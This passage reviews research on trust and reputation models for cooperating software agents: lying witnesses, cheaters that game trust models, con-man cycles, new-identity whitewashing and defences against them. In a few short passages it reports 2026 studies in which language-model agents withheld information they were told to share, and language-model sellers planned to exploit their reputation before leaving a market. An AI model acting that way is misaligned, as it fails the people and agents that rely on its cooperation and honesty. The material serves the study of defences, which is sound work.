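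The rule also lets a liar gain trust by giving very little help. A reciprocator counts a witness's report in full if its balance with that witness is even slightly positive. Suppose a liar delivers one package for a reciprocator to an address 1 unit away, on a road the liar is already taking. This adds 1 unit to the liar's work and saves the reciprocator 2. The reciprocator will then count in full a report of +10 from the liar about an exploiter. The liar keeps this influence until the reciprocator has done 2 units of work helping it in return. If the liar never asks that reciprocator for help, it can keep vouching for exploiters that do.

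No exploiter in the 2002 experiments could try this, because agents never changed strategy. Weighting each report by how much the witness has helped, or limiting the balance a witness can report, would presumably make such lies less effective, though Sen tested neither.

Sen and Dutta (2002), in *The evolution and stability of cooperative traits*, call the fixed mix of strategies a major shortcoming of the earlier experiments. They argue that rational agents would switch to whatever behavior they saw performing best. An exploiter might then become a reciprocator because reciprocators finished sooner, but it might also learn to help just enough for others to trust it.

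### Agents with different skills

In the delivery experiments, any agent could carry any package. In *Emergence of Stable Coalitions via Negotiation of Task Exchanges*, Dutta and Sen (2002) gave each agent expertise in one of three job types, which it could do faster and better than the other two. A requester had to learn from experience which agents were good at which jobs. Reciprocators still accepted opinions only from agents that had helped them, and exploiters lied about agents that had been helpful.

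In evenly split groups of 100, exploiters spent less time on their jobs than reciprocators until each agent had about 300 jobs, after which reciprocators spent less. Work quality followed a similar pattern. Reciprocators may have taken longer to get ahead because they had to learn about both skill and willingness. In another set of experiments, though, with only 20 or 40 jobs per agent, reciprocators had larger average savings than exploiters. The number of jobs reciprocators need to get ahead therefore seems to depend on what is measured.

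Different skills also make honest partnerships more valuable. In a group of 30 reciprocators with 2,000 jobs each, Dutta and Sen found that a favour saved about 10 units on average between agents with different skills, but less than 1 between agents with the same skill. An exploiter that loses such partners because of its reputation therefore loses more than an exploiter in the delivery experiments, where any partner could provide the help.

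### Judging helpfulness by accepted requests

A helper can also track how often others agree to help it, which would identify an agent that refuses everyone. In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, by Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, each agent calculates the share of its requests to another agent that the other has accepted. It also averages these shares to judge how helpful the population is as a whole.

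If a requester has usually been helpful, the helper becomes more willing to help it, even in a mostly unhelpful population. If both the requester and the population have been unhelpful, the helper reduces its probability of helping to as little as 0.1. In a mostly helpful population, it gives an unhelpful requester a few chances to improve before doing the same.

In simulations with 10 and 30 agents, this reduced exploitation once the agents had interacted often enough. A single unhelpful agent did well for longer in the larger population, as Sen's results would suggest. When half the agents were unhelpful, the helpful ones still completed more tasks on average than the unhelpful ones. They did worse than in a mostly helpful population, partly because they kept asking unhelpful agents for help.

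These agents don't consult witnesses, so nobody can mislead them with false reports. They can still be misled because they count accepting a request as helpful even if the helper then fails. An exploiter could accept every request and do the work badly or not at all. Frasheri and colleagues recognise this flaw and propose measuring expertise as well.

### Willingness to help among language-model agents

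An agent that refuses to help isn't necessarily an exploiter. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight language models. Ten copies of the same model each needed pieces of information that the others held. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The agents' instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 15% when a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, and 95% when the program answered all the requests and o3 only had to make them and submit its tasks. o3 therefore did poorly mainly because it didn't send what others asked for, although it gained nothing by withholding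 it.

A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information. Reciprocity gives agents a similar incentive, since helping others improves their chance of getting help later. But an agent that reciprocates can't tell from a refusal whether the other agent is exploiting it or just needs a reason to help.

Models also differ in how they respond to a struggling peer. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent working on a coding task saw messages from another agent that was having trouble with a mathematical proof. Gemini offered practical help most often, but in only 29% of sessions. It was the only model that offered practical help more often than comfort.

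Lying witnesses also appear in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-interested language-model agents that never meet the same partner twice. In each round, one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. The recipient can't return the favour, but it can post a public message about how the donor behaved, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help.

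Cooperation can be stable if this game continues indefinitely and agents value a payoff in the next round at no less than cost/benefit times the same payoff now. If helping costs 1 and gives the other agent 3, the next round has to count for at least a third as much as the present one. Refusing everyone is also stable, so public messages don't guarantee cooperation. All four reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested refused every time without public messages, but helped in 69% to 100% of rounds with them.

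Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that never helped, praised each other and criticized the honest agents, much like Sen's collaborative liars. With most of the models, honest agents still earned more than the two liars. The honest agents compared public messages with their own experience, gave less weight to invented criticism and became less willing to help agents that repeatedly refused. The result is encouraging because agents that never meet twice can't wait for a witness to help them before deciding whether to believe it. But two liars are a mild test, since Sen's believing reciprocators also coped with a small proportion of collaborative liars and failed when there were more.

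## Trust models that check announcements and testimony

Sen's delivery agents believed a witness if it had helped them, although a helpful agent can still lie. Other trust models test honesty directly, by comparing what an agent announces with what it then does, or what a witness reports with what the listener later experiences.

*Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies* (Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos, 2000) presents a model, built around announcements, for open systems that contain both selfish and cooperative agents. *Vertrauen und Betrug in Multi-Agenten Systemen* (Schillo, 2000), a longer report in German, gives the example of competing haulage firms. The firms could save money by swapping inconvenient orders, but each keeps even its worst ones because it can't be sure that a rival would return the favour.

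### Announcing a move before making it

The model is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the defector gets 5. An agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

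Schillo adds announcements and a choice of partner. Agents start with 20 points, and each round has five steps:

1. Each agent pays 1 point to take part.
2. An agent picked at random offers to play and announces its move. The others decline, or offer themselves and announce theirs. The first agent may question witnesses before it picks a partner. Other agents then take their turn at making an offer.
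3. The partners make their real moves at the same time.
4. Each agent learns what its neighbours announced and what they did.
5. The agents collect their points. Any agent without a partner gets its entry fee back.

An agent can announce that it will cooperate and then defect, gaining 5 points at its partner's expense, much as an exploiter gains by leading others to expect a favour in return. But the agent's neighbours see the broken promise and can refuse to play with it. An agent that nobody will play with earns nothing, so the group can punish liars without a central authority.

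### Separating honesty from generosity

An agent's generosity, A, is the probability that it cooperates (Schillo's word is altruism). Its honesty, E, is the probability that it does what it announced. A selfish agent can be honest by announcing that it will defect, which gives others the chance to avoid it. An agent that means to cooperate has no reason to announce the opposite. An offer to cooperate therefore comes either from an agent that will cooperate or from a selfish one that is lying, and the probability that the offer is genuine is

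V = A / (A + (1 − A)(1 − E))

Suppose agent Q plays twelve rounds. It cooperates in eight, as announced. It defects in the other four, three times after saying it would and once after promising to cooperate. Q has offered to cooperate nine times and kept its word eight times, so V is 8/9, or 0.89. The formula gives the same result with A = 2/3 and E = 3/4. The table compares Q with two other agents from Schillo's examples.

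| Agent | Generosity | Honesty | Chance that its offer is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| R | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Q is a safer partner than R or S, although a helper that considered only honesty would choose R and one that considered only generosity would choose S.

Net of the entry fee, an agent that cooperates gains 2 points if its partner keeps its word and loses 1 if it doesn't, so playing is worthwhile on average when V is above 1/3. All three agents are well above this threshold, so here the estimate matters mainly for choosing among partners.

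Schillo measures an agent's honesty as the share of all its interactions in which it did what it announced, which for Q is 11/12. But the E in the formula is the probability that an agent tells the truth when it is about to defect, which for Q is only 3/4. An observer that used 11/12 for E would get 0.96 instead of 0.89 and trust Q too much. It could avoid this error by looking only at Q's offers to cooperate and calculating the share that Q kept.

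### Reconstructing what a witness left out

An agent that has seen too little of a possible partner to estimate either number asks witnesses. A witness also wants to be chosen as a partner, so it has a reason to make its rivals look bad. Schillo argues that a witness won't invent broken promises, because it would have to say in which round each one happened and the listener might have watched that game. Leaving out a rival's good behavior is safer, so witnesses in the model report everything bad they have seen but report each good observation only with probability p.

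If the listener knows p, it can estimate how much is missing. A witness that reports e good observations has probably made e/p of them, so the number it has hidden is about

k = e/p − e

For example, if a witness with a p of 0.5 reports that an agent kept two announcements and broke four, the witness has probably hidden two more that the agent kept. The listener should therefore count four kept out of eight instead of two out of six.

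The formula gives nothing to work with when the witness reports no good observations at all. Schillo then uses

k = ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

which is the number of good observations that the witness would have an even chance of hiding completely. If p is 0.5 this is 1, and if p is 0.2 it is about 3.

Averaging several reports can mislead even when every witness is honest. Suppose an agent kept 6 of its 14 announcements, or 43%. Two witnesses both saw the 6 kept announcements, but each saw a different 4 of the 8 broken ones. Both truthfully report 60%, so the average is also 60%. Schillo has witnesses report round by round, so that the listener can merge the reports and count each round once.

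The hidden observations may overlap too. Suppose two witnesses report 11 observations that cover only nine different rounds, three good and six bad, and the listener estimates that the witnesses have hidden 1.8 good observations between them. The listener assumes that hidden observations overlap as much as reported ones, so it adds 1.8 × 9/11, or about 1.5, good rounds. Its estimate of the agent's honesty rises from 3/9, or 0.33, to about 4.5/10.5, or 0.43.

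This correction lets a listener learn even from a witness it knows to be dishonest, but only if the witness lies in the expected way. Suppose the listener believes that a witness reports only a quarter of the kept promises it sees. If that witness is an accomplice and invents three kept promises, the listener will add nine more. Sen's collaborative liars, which praised one another, would gain more from a listener that made this correction than from one that took their reports at face value.

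The listener must also learn p, either by watching how often the witness keeps its own announcements or by asking other witnesses about it. In the simulations, a single number determines both how often an agent lies about its next move and how often it withholds good observations, so watching an agent play reveals how it will testify. Real agents may be less consistent. For example, a haulage firm might keep every contract but never report anything good about a competitor.

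### How much the witnesses helped

Schillo ran eight series of simulations over 50 rounds, with agents that differed in generosity and had honesty values of 0.01, 0.33, 0.66 or 0.99. Some agents used witness reports and the correction, while a control group relied on its own observations. Schillo also varied how many neighbours an agent could watch and how many witnesses it could question.

Using witnesses improved agents' performance by more than 15%, even though the agents knew nothing about one another at the start. Witnesses were especially useful when agents could observe little for themselves. This is good evidence that edited testimony is better than none, but weaker evidence that the model handles deceit in general, because the simulated witnesses lied only by leaving things out, as the correction assumes.

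### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, allow witnesses to change their ratings as well as withhold them. Their agents rate each interaction from 0 to 1. A lying witness replaces a true rating x in one of three ways, where α sets how much it exaggerates:

| Kind of false rating | Rating it gives | If x = 0.8 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
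| Complementary | 1 − x | 0.20 |
| Exaggerated positive | α + x − αx | 0.82 |
| Exaggerated negative | x − αx/(1 − α) | 0.71 |

In Yu and Singh's model, witnesses report three numbers instead of an average. Belief, b, is the share of their ratings at or above an upper threshold (0.5 in the experiments). Disbelief, d, is the share at or below a lower threshold (0.1). The rest is uncertainty, u. If an agent has no experience of another, b and d are 0 and u is 1. The model can therefore distinguish having no reason to trust an agent from having a reason not to, which a single number near the middle of the scale would not do.

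To combine two reports, the listener uses a rule from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, a branch of statistics that treats uncertainty separately from disbelief. It first measures how far the reports contradict each other:

K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

It then calculates

- b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)
- d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / (1 − K)
- u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

Two reports that agree reinforce each other, and a completely uncertain report changes nothing. The rule assumes that the reports rest on separate evidence, so witnesses pass on only what they have experienced themselves. This prevents a rumour from being counted several times.

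### One update of a witness's weight

Suppose helper B wants to know whether agent A is likely to return a favour. Two witnesses have each asked A for help eight times, and each rated A 0.1 six times and 0.3 twice. The honest witness reports a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The other witness lies by subtracting each rating from 1, which turns every 0.1 into 0.9 and every 0.3 into 0.7. All eight false ratings are above the upper threshold, so the liar reports a belief of 1.

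K is 0.75, and the combined belief is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so B concludes that A is certainly trustworthy. The result matches the liar's testimony because the liar expressed no uncertainty and the honest witness expressed some.

B then deals with A and gives it a rating of 0.2. To compare the reports with this experience, B converts each one into a probability:

P = (b + u) / (1 + u)

The liar's report becomes 1, and the honest one becomes 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. B multiplies each witness's weight, which starts at 1, by

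θ = 1 − |P − ρ| / 2

where ρ is B's own rating. (Yu and Singh allow harsher or milder penalties, and this is their middle setting.) The liar was off by 0.8, so its weight falls to 0.6. The honest witness keeps its weight of 1.

Both witnesses then give the same reports as before, this time about another unreliable agent, C. B multiplies the belief in the liar's report by 0.6 and moves the rest to uncertainty, so the report becomes 0.6 belief and 0.4 uncertainty. Combining the two reports now gives about 0.27 belief, 0.55 disbelief and 0.18 uncertainty, or a probability of 0.38. If the correct probability for C is also 0.2, B's error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.18 after one correction.

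Since θ is never above 1, a witness can't regain lost weight. An honest witness that was unlucky stays discounted, though other witnesses also lose weight when they make mistakes.

### How quickly the liars lost influence

Yu and Singh tested this with 100 agents, of which 10 gave complementary ratings, 10 exaggerated upwards and 10 exaggerated downwards. An agent found witnesses by asking its neighbours, who either answered or referred it to others, in chains of up to six referrals.

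The average error in predicting how an agent would behave fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 simulation cycles and to below 0.05 after 8,000. One randomly chosen agent made a query in each cycle, so 8,000 cycles correspond to about 80 queries per agent. The average weight of the complementary liars fell from 1 to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 cycles. Witnesses that exaggerated lost less weight because their reports were closer to the truth.

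After 5,000 cycles, consulting six witnesses instead of one reduced the error only from 20% to 17%. Yu and Singh suggest that the reduction was small partly because only a tenth of the agents inverted their ratings. The share of liars stayed at 30% throughout, so a designer can't learn from these results how many liars the method can withstand.

### TRAVOS and a growing share of liars

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, varied the share of liars. Their model starts with the beta estimate from the helper's own experience and uses witness reports only if that experience is too limited for a confident estimate. It discounts each report according to how accurate similar reports from that witness have been.

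The model divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges. If a witness says that an agent keeps its agreements 90% of the time, the helper looks up earlier occasions when this witness gave a figure between 0.8 and 1, and counts how often those agents kept their agreements with the helper. From these counts it calculates the probability that the agent's true rate lies between 0.8 and 1. For a witness with no record, the probability is 0.2, since each of the five ranges is equally likely. With ten earlier cases, it is about 0.91 if the agents kept all ten agreements and almost 0 if they kept only two.

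The helper moves the report towards "no information" by a corresponding amount. A claim of 90% becomes 58% if the witness is unknown and about 87% if the witness has the perfect record of ten cases.

The model also reduces the amount of evidence that the witness claims to have. If an unknown witness reports 900 good experiences with an agent and 100 bad ones, the helper counts this as about 1.0 good experience and 0.5 bad ones under the formulas of Teacy and colleagues. This prevents a liar from outweighing honest witnesses by inventing a large enough balance, which was possible under Sen's believing strategy.

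In the tests, a consumer had to estimate the reliability of 101 providers using only the reports of 20 witnesses. The providers' true reliabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Liars reported the opposite of what they had experienced. A consumer that ignored every witness and always guessed 0.5 would have an average error of about 0.25, and one that fully believed a group made up only of liars would have an average error of about 0.5.

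- With no liars, TRAVOS did better than the constant guess.
- With 50% liars, it still did better, and its error fell as the consumer gained experience with the witnesses.
- With 100% liars, it did worse than the constant guess, although experience again reduced the error.

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of Jøsang and Ismail's system that discards reports far from the average. TRAVOS was at least as accurate in every test with liars. The other system was slightly more accurate when every witness was honest but imprecise and the consumer had little experience of them, probably because the witnesses' errors cancelled out. Discarding unusual reports depends on an honest majority, which may not exist. If no honest agent has dealt with a newcomer, only agents with a reason to lie will offer an opinion about it.

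### Personal trust, hearsay and a TRAVOS-like model in 2026

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) compared several ways for learning agents to estimate trust. The personal trust model used only an agent's own experience and gave more weight to recent moves. The hearsay model used only witness reports, weighted by each witness's credibility. The TRAVOS-like model combined the two and relied more on witnesses when direct experience was scarce. Another agent inferred which of three types its opponent was, and an "adversarial" agent sent false reports.

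Each agent played 25 rounds against each of 47 strategies, and Babashov and Gini repeated the tournament with five random seeds. The table shows average scores per match. Mutual cooperation in every round would give 75. The effect size, calculated from the published test statistics, is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation.

| Agent | Average score | Effect size compared with the adversarial agent |
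|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS-like | 63.3 | 0.76 |
| Hearsay | 63.3 | 0.76 |
| Personal trust | 61.4 | 0.65 |
| Inferred type | 53.6 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial | 45.2 | – |

The first three effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the TRAVOS-like model and personal trust was far from significant, with an effect size of only 0.08. Almost all of that difference came from probing opponents, which test whether they can get away with defecting. Against them, the TRAVOS-like agent averaged 50.4 and the personal-trust agent 33.2. Early warnings from witnesses would plausibly help most against such opponents, but Babashov and Gini did not test this group separately.

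The comparison doesn't establish that checking witnesses is worthwhile. Hearsay and the TRAVOS-like model had identical scores against every class of opponent, so adding direct experience made no measurable difference. The agents could also use a neural network to spread trust information and a search procedure to plan ahead, and Babashov and Gini did not remove these parts one at a time to see which mattered. The large effects are differences from an agent that, by their account, tended to defect and so missed the rewards of cooperation, and outscoring that agent doesn't show resistance to its false reports.

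A more basic problem is that the payoffs do not form a true prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that expects its partner to defect protects itself by defecting too. Here, mutual defection gives an agent −1 and cooperating with a defector gives it 0, so it would lose a point by defecting. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a trust model protects a helper from exploitation.

### What has to be in place before these models work

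All the models need repeated contact between agents, but they differ in which agents must interact. In Schillo's game, a helper can learn about a partner it has never met by watching that agent play with others, as long as announcements and moves are public. Yu and Singh's agents and TRAVOS need repeated dealings with the agents that witnesses describe, to test what the witnesses said. When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had only ten past interactions with each of them, TRAVOS's estimates were for a time worse than estimates from direct experience alone. With 20 interactions, this problem disappeared.

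A helper also has to recognise a liar that returns under a new name, and how much the liar gains from the change depends on how the model treats strangers. Yu and Singh give every new witness full weight, so a discredited liar can recover all its influence by changing its name. In TRAVOS, it would start again with an accuracy of 0.2, which would give it little influence. Schillo's agents question only witnesses they already have some information about, so a liar with a new name would at first have no influence.

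Witnesses must have had experiences comparable to the helper's, which is difficult among agents that trade favours. A reciprocative agent may help a witness that has often helped it and refuse a stranger the same day. The witness's praise is true but predicts the stranger's treatment badly, so the stranger will give the witness's reports less weight. Teacy and colleagues accept this, because even an honest report is of little use if it doesn't predict how an agent will treat the listener. A low weight is therefore not proof that a witness lied. Schillo's model avoids some of the difficulty by having witnesses report particular rounds, but it still assumes that an agent is equally generous to everyone.

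The number of honest witnesses matters most at the beginning. Yu and Singh's agents believe everyone equally until they have experience, so a large majority of liars would probably dominate their early decisions. TRAVOS gives testimony little weight at first and still works when 50% of witnesses lie, but if every witness lies, a helper does better to ignore them all. Schillo's correction can extract information from witnesses that all withhold good news, if the helper has estimated how often they do it.

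Each estimate also depends on agents continuing to behave as they have so far. Yu and Singh assume for simplicity that witnesses are consistent, and Schillo's agents keep the same generosity and honesty throughout. Teacy and colleagues call the assumption unsafe because an agent may well change its behavior over time, and some may do so as a strategy.

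## Cheaters that adapt to the trust model

An agent that knows others keep records of its behavior can choose when to be honest. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five trust models against sellers that did this in a simulated marketplace. Researchers had often tested such models only on agents that behaved consistently or cheated at random, whose past behavior was a fair guide to their next transaction.

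A buyer that pays in advance is in much the same position as a helper that expects a favour in return. Each gives something up first and finds out later whether the other agent keeps its promise.

### The marketplace

The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a plan for cheating. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, so buyers chose between them by trust alone. A buyer paid at once and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated.

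An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A cheat sent nothing and kept the whole price, so it could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Kerr and Cohen ran each market for 1,000 simulated days and compared average profits over the last 500, when buyers had had time to learn. They also favoured the trust models by having buyers always report truthfully and letting each buyer hear from every other.

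Three of the models were the beta reputation system, TRAVOS and a version of Yu and Singh's model. In the fourth, by Tran and Cohen, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In the fifth, Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, sellers need "trust units" to trade. For each sale, the market's operator holds a number of the seller's units proportional to the price. The seller gets them back with a few more if it is honest and loses them if it cheats.

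The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100%, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Seller's behavior | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random, half the time | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens new accounts | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
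| Always cheats and keeps opening new accounts | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Delivers honestly but sells through many accounts | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |

Every model except Tran and Cohen's made honesty more profitable than random cheating. Each model failed against at least three of the four planned strategies, even though Kerr and Cohen chose the details of the plans arbitrarily and didn't tune them. The figures come from single runs, but Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

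### Honest on small transactions, dishonest on large ones

Many trust models give a one-dollar transaction the same weight as a thousand-dollar one. A seller can therefore build a good record through cheap sales and then use it to commit a few large frauds, much as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did.

The same trick works with favours. Suppose agent A promises agent B nine small favours and does them all, saving B 2 minutes each time. A then asks for a favour that takes B 60 minutes, promises to return it and never does. B has lost 42 minutes overall, but A has kept nine promises out of ten, so its beta estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. After ten rounds of this, B has lost 420 minutes and A's estimate has risen to 91/102, or 0.89.

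In Kerr and Cohen's market, this plan beat every model except Basic Trunits. Judging from their sales and profits, the cheats beat the other four models while withholding only 15% to 19% of what they sold, measured by price.

TRAVOS did worse here than the simpler beta system. A TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops consulting other buyers, so it misses their warnings when the seller begins to cheat. Kerr and Cohen also suggest that testing witnesses slowed buyers down needlessly, since all the witnesses in this market were honest.

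B could weight each promise by the minutes at stake. B's estimate of A's trustworthiness would then fall from 19/20, or 0.95, to 19/80, or 0.24, after the first large fraud. But this weighting exposes A only after B has lost an hour.

Basic Trunits also limits the size of a sale to what the seller's units can cover. Its weakness is that a seller with a steady honest business earns more units than it needs, and can use the surplus to cheat without losing any honest sales.

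### Cheating before the complaints arrive

A seller knows when it takes the money that it will cheat, but the buyer finds out two weeks later. In the meantime, the seller can use the same record to cheat any number of other buyers. Kerr and Cohen's sellers therefore behaved well for 45 days, cheated for 15 and abandoned their accounts.

This worked best against Yu and Singh's model. Under the beta system and TRAVOS it succeeded only the first time. When the cheats returned with new accounts, buyers had already pooled enough reports to identify the reliable sellers, and they preferred those sellers to strangers.

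An agent that asks for favours has a similar opportunity. If A promises to return B's favour next week, it can make the same promise to ten other helpers before B has any reason to complain. Sen's delivery agents would be less vulnerable to this, because a helper's balance with A falls as soon as the helper does A a favour. If the helpers share their balances honestly, the next one A asks can see what A owes before A has broken a promise.

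Basic Trunits gives similar protection, since a seller can't use the same units to back two sales at once. The plan still did slightly better than honesty under Basic Trunits because the operator gave every new account some starting units.

Sharing balances or holding units doesn't help against an agent that is about to leave for good, because the agent no longer needs its reputation and can use it all up. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined the plans of language-model sellers to see which weaknesses they meant to exploit. This was the only one that every seller planned to use.

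### Returning under a new name

A cheater can escape a bad record by opening a new account, which some researchers call whitewashing (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). In Kerr and Cohen's market, sellers that did this and never delivered anything made at least twice the profit of honest sellers under every trust model tested.

These sellers also made it harder for buyers to learn. Since they never intended to deliver, they could advertise every product, including those they couldn't make. If one honest seller and one cheat each offer a product, a buyer with no information has an even chance of choosing the honest one, but the chance falls to one in ten if the cheat uses nine accounts. The buyer also learns nothing useful from a bad purchase, because the cheat abandons the account.

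Sellers that used many accounts but delivered every order also did well. They took sales from other honest sellers by making one business look like several, which misled buyers only about who was selling.

A cheating seller doesn't need to know which trust model buyers use. Kerr and Cohen had sellers run all but one of the cheating plans at once through separate accounts, excluding the plan that used many accounts for honest sales because it was so successful by itself. Accounts that buyers distrusted stood idle. The cheating sellers made between 2.9 and 68 times the profit of honest sellers, depending on the trust model.

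### Why honest newcomers pay for free identities

Trusting newcomers less would make a new name less valuable. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much less to trust them and how much honest newcomers lose as a result.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a proportion α of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free.

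If names were permanent, everyone could cooperate with newcomers and defect only against players that had broken the rules in the previous round. A player that cheated would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next round, so few would want to cheat. If players can change names freely, a cheater can keep its gain of 1 and return as a newcomer, and others will cooperate with it again.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, but in a proportion q of rounds they defect against it. A cheat that takes a new name then has something to lose in those rounds:

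- If it meets an established player, it gets −1 instead of 1.
- If it meets another newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had under its old name.

The chance of meeting an established player is about 1 − α, and so is the chance that the cheat is still in the game at all. Leaving out the effect of mistakes, cheating doesn't pay if

q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be at least 0.58. A newcomer then gets about −0.05 on average in its first round, instead of the 1 it would get if others trusted it. It recovers half of this loss later by treating other newcomers the same way. Over an average stay of ten rounds, it earns 9.47 instead of 10, although it never did anything wrong.

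The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), so the loss grows when players come and go more quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. To deter cheating, any arrangement must make an established name sufficiently more valuable than a new one. Defecting against newcomers does this with the least waste, because the established player gains half of what the newcomer loses.

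Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Trusting newcomers with small stakes first and larger ones later is also less efficient in this model, because nobody gains what the newcomer gives up.

Early internet support groups faced this problem with people seeking help. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1998 newspaper report about a woman who claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy online. When the group found her out, she joined others with new stories, the last known being that she was dying of AIDS. After another deception, a group for parents of premature babies began to check that its members really were parents, and some newcomers found the suspicion off-putting.

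### Fees, deposits and permanent names

A fee for each new name deters cheating without anyone having to mistreat newcomers, but the right fee depends on how much players value money. If wealthy players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do, the fee has to be more than 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player that expects to stay for ten rounds can earn at most about 10, so it won't join. A fee low enough for poor players to join wouldn't deter wealthy ones from cheating.

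An agent that pays a deposit gets it back if it behaves well. A deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee, although they still need to have the money. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a seller gains $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one but forfeits $8 if the buyer proves it, for a net loss of $2. Like the postmen's penalties, a deposit needs somebody to enforce it. It must also be something the agent would mind losing, unlike the free units that Basic Trunits gives to new accounts.

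Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that a person can get only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name per person for a particular community. Encryption keeps the intermediary from learning which name it has certified, so members can stay anonymous. People may still use other names, but nobody has reason to trust those names. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes.

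For software agents, the intermediary would have to check the owners, because one owner can run any number of copies. An owner who borrowed other people's identities could still get several names.

### Regaining trust after each betrayal

A cheater can also keep its identity and repair its reputation between frauds. *DART* (Salehi-Abari and White) describes a testbed for studying this behaviour. Agents in the testbed play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their network neighbours and can drop those they distrust.

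In one experiment, a "con man" cooperated a fixed number of times, defected once and then repeated the cycle. Its partner rated it from −1 to 1 using a trust model called Regret. The con man's score settled at 0.66 with five cooperations per defection and reached 0.95 with 40. FIRE, a trust model that gives more weight to recent behavior, reacted more strongly to each defection. However, Salehi-Abari and White's *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* reports that a con man with a suitable cycle can always exploit Regret, FIRE and a model by Yu and Singh.

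Forgetting old evidence can even help the con man. Suppose A keeps nine promises, breaks the tenth and repeats this pattern indefinitely. If B never forgets, its beta estimate of A settles at about 0.90, while its estimate of an agent that is always honest approaches 1. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the estimate of A drops to 0.70 after each broken promise but recovers to 0.84 before the next one. The estimate of an always honest agent can't exceed 0.86, so B can hardly tell the two apart just before A cheats.

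Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, reduces trust more after each defection and then restores it more slowly. The con man ended with a low score whichever cycle it used. The same penalties would also apply to an honest agent whose motor breaks down on every sixth job.

These experiments measured the con man's trust score, not whether its pattern was profitable. Its partner copied the con man's previous move, so each time the con man defected, the partner defected in the next round. With the testbed's default payoffs, a con man that defected once after every five cooperations would earn 17 points every six rounds, and an honest agent would earn 18. The pattern becomes dangerous when the con man saves its defections for interactions with higher stakes.

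### Helpful agents that recommend cheats

Salehi-Abari and White also tested a group attack, using "enticers" that always cooperated with their neighbours but gave good ratings to malicious agents.

One experiment compared two societies of 200 agents, each with 150 that used a trust model. In the first society, the other 50 were malicious, and after 400 steps they had become separated from the rest. In the second, 40 were malicious and 10 were enticers. The two sides stayed connected, and the agents that used the trust model had to drop considerably more neighbours, although they faced fewer malicious agents. They had kept the enticers as neighbours and believed their recommendations because the enticers treated them well.

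Agents that kept a separate score for each neighbour's honesty as a witness dropped far fewer neighbours. Sen's learned trust has no such score, so it would be open to this attack. TRAVOS should be less vulnerable.

Agents that help everyone can also sustain cheating. In another set of simulations, 34% of agents were malicious, and Salehi-Abari and White gradually replaced agents that used a trust model with "naive" ones that always cooperated. The remaining trust-model users earned about 3 points per interaction throughout. The malicious agents earned more as naive agents became more common, and overtook the trust-model users when 44% of the population was naive. A trust model can therefore protect the agents that use it even while cheaters earn more than they do.

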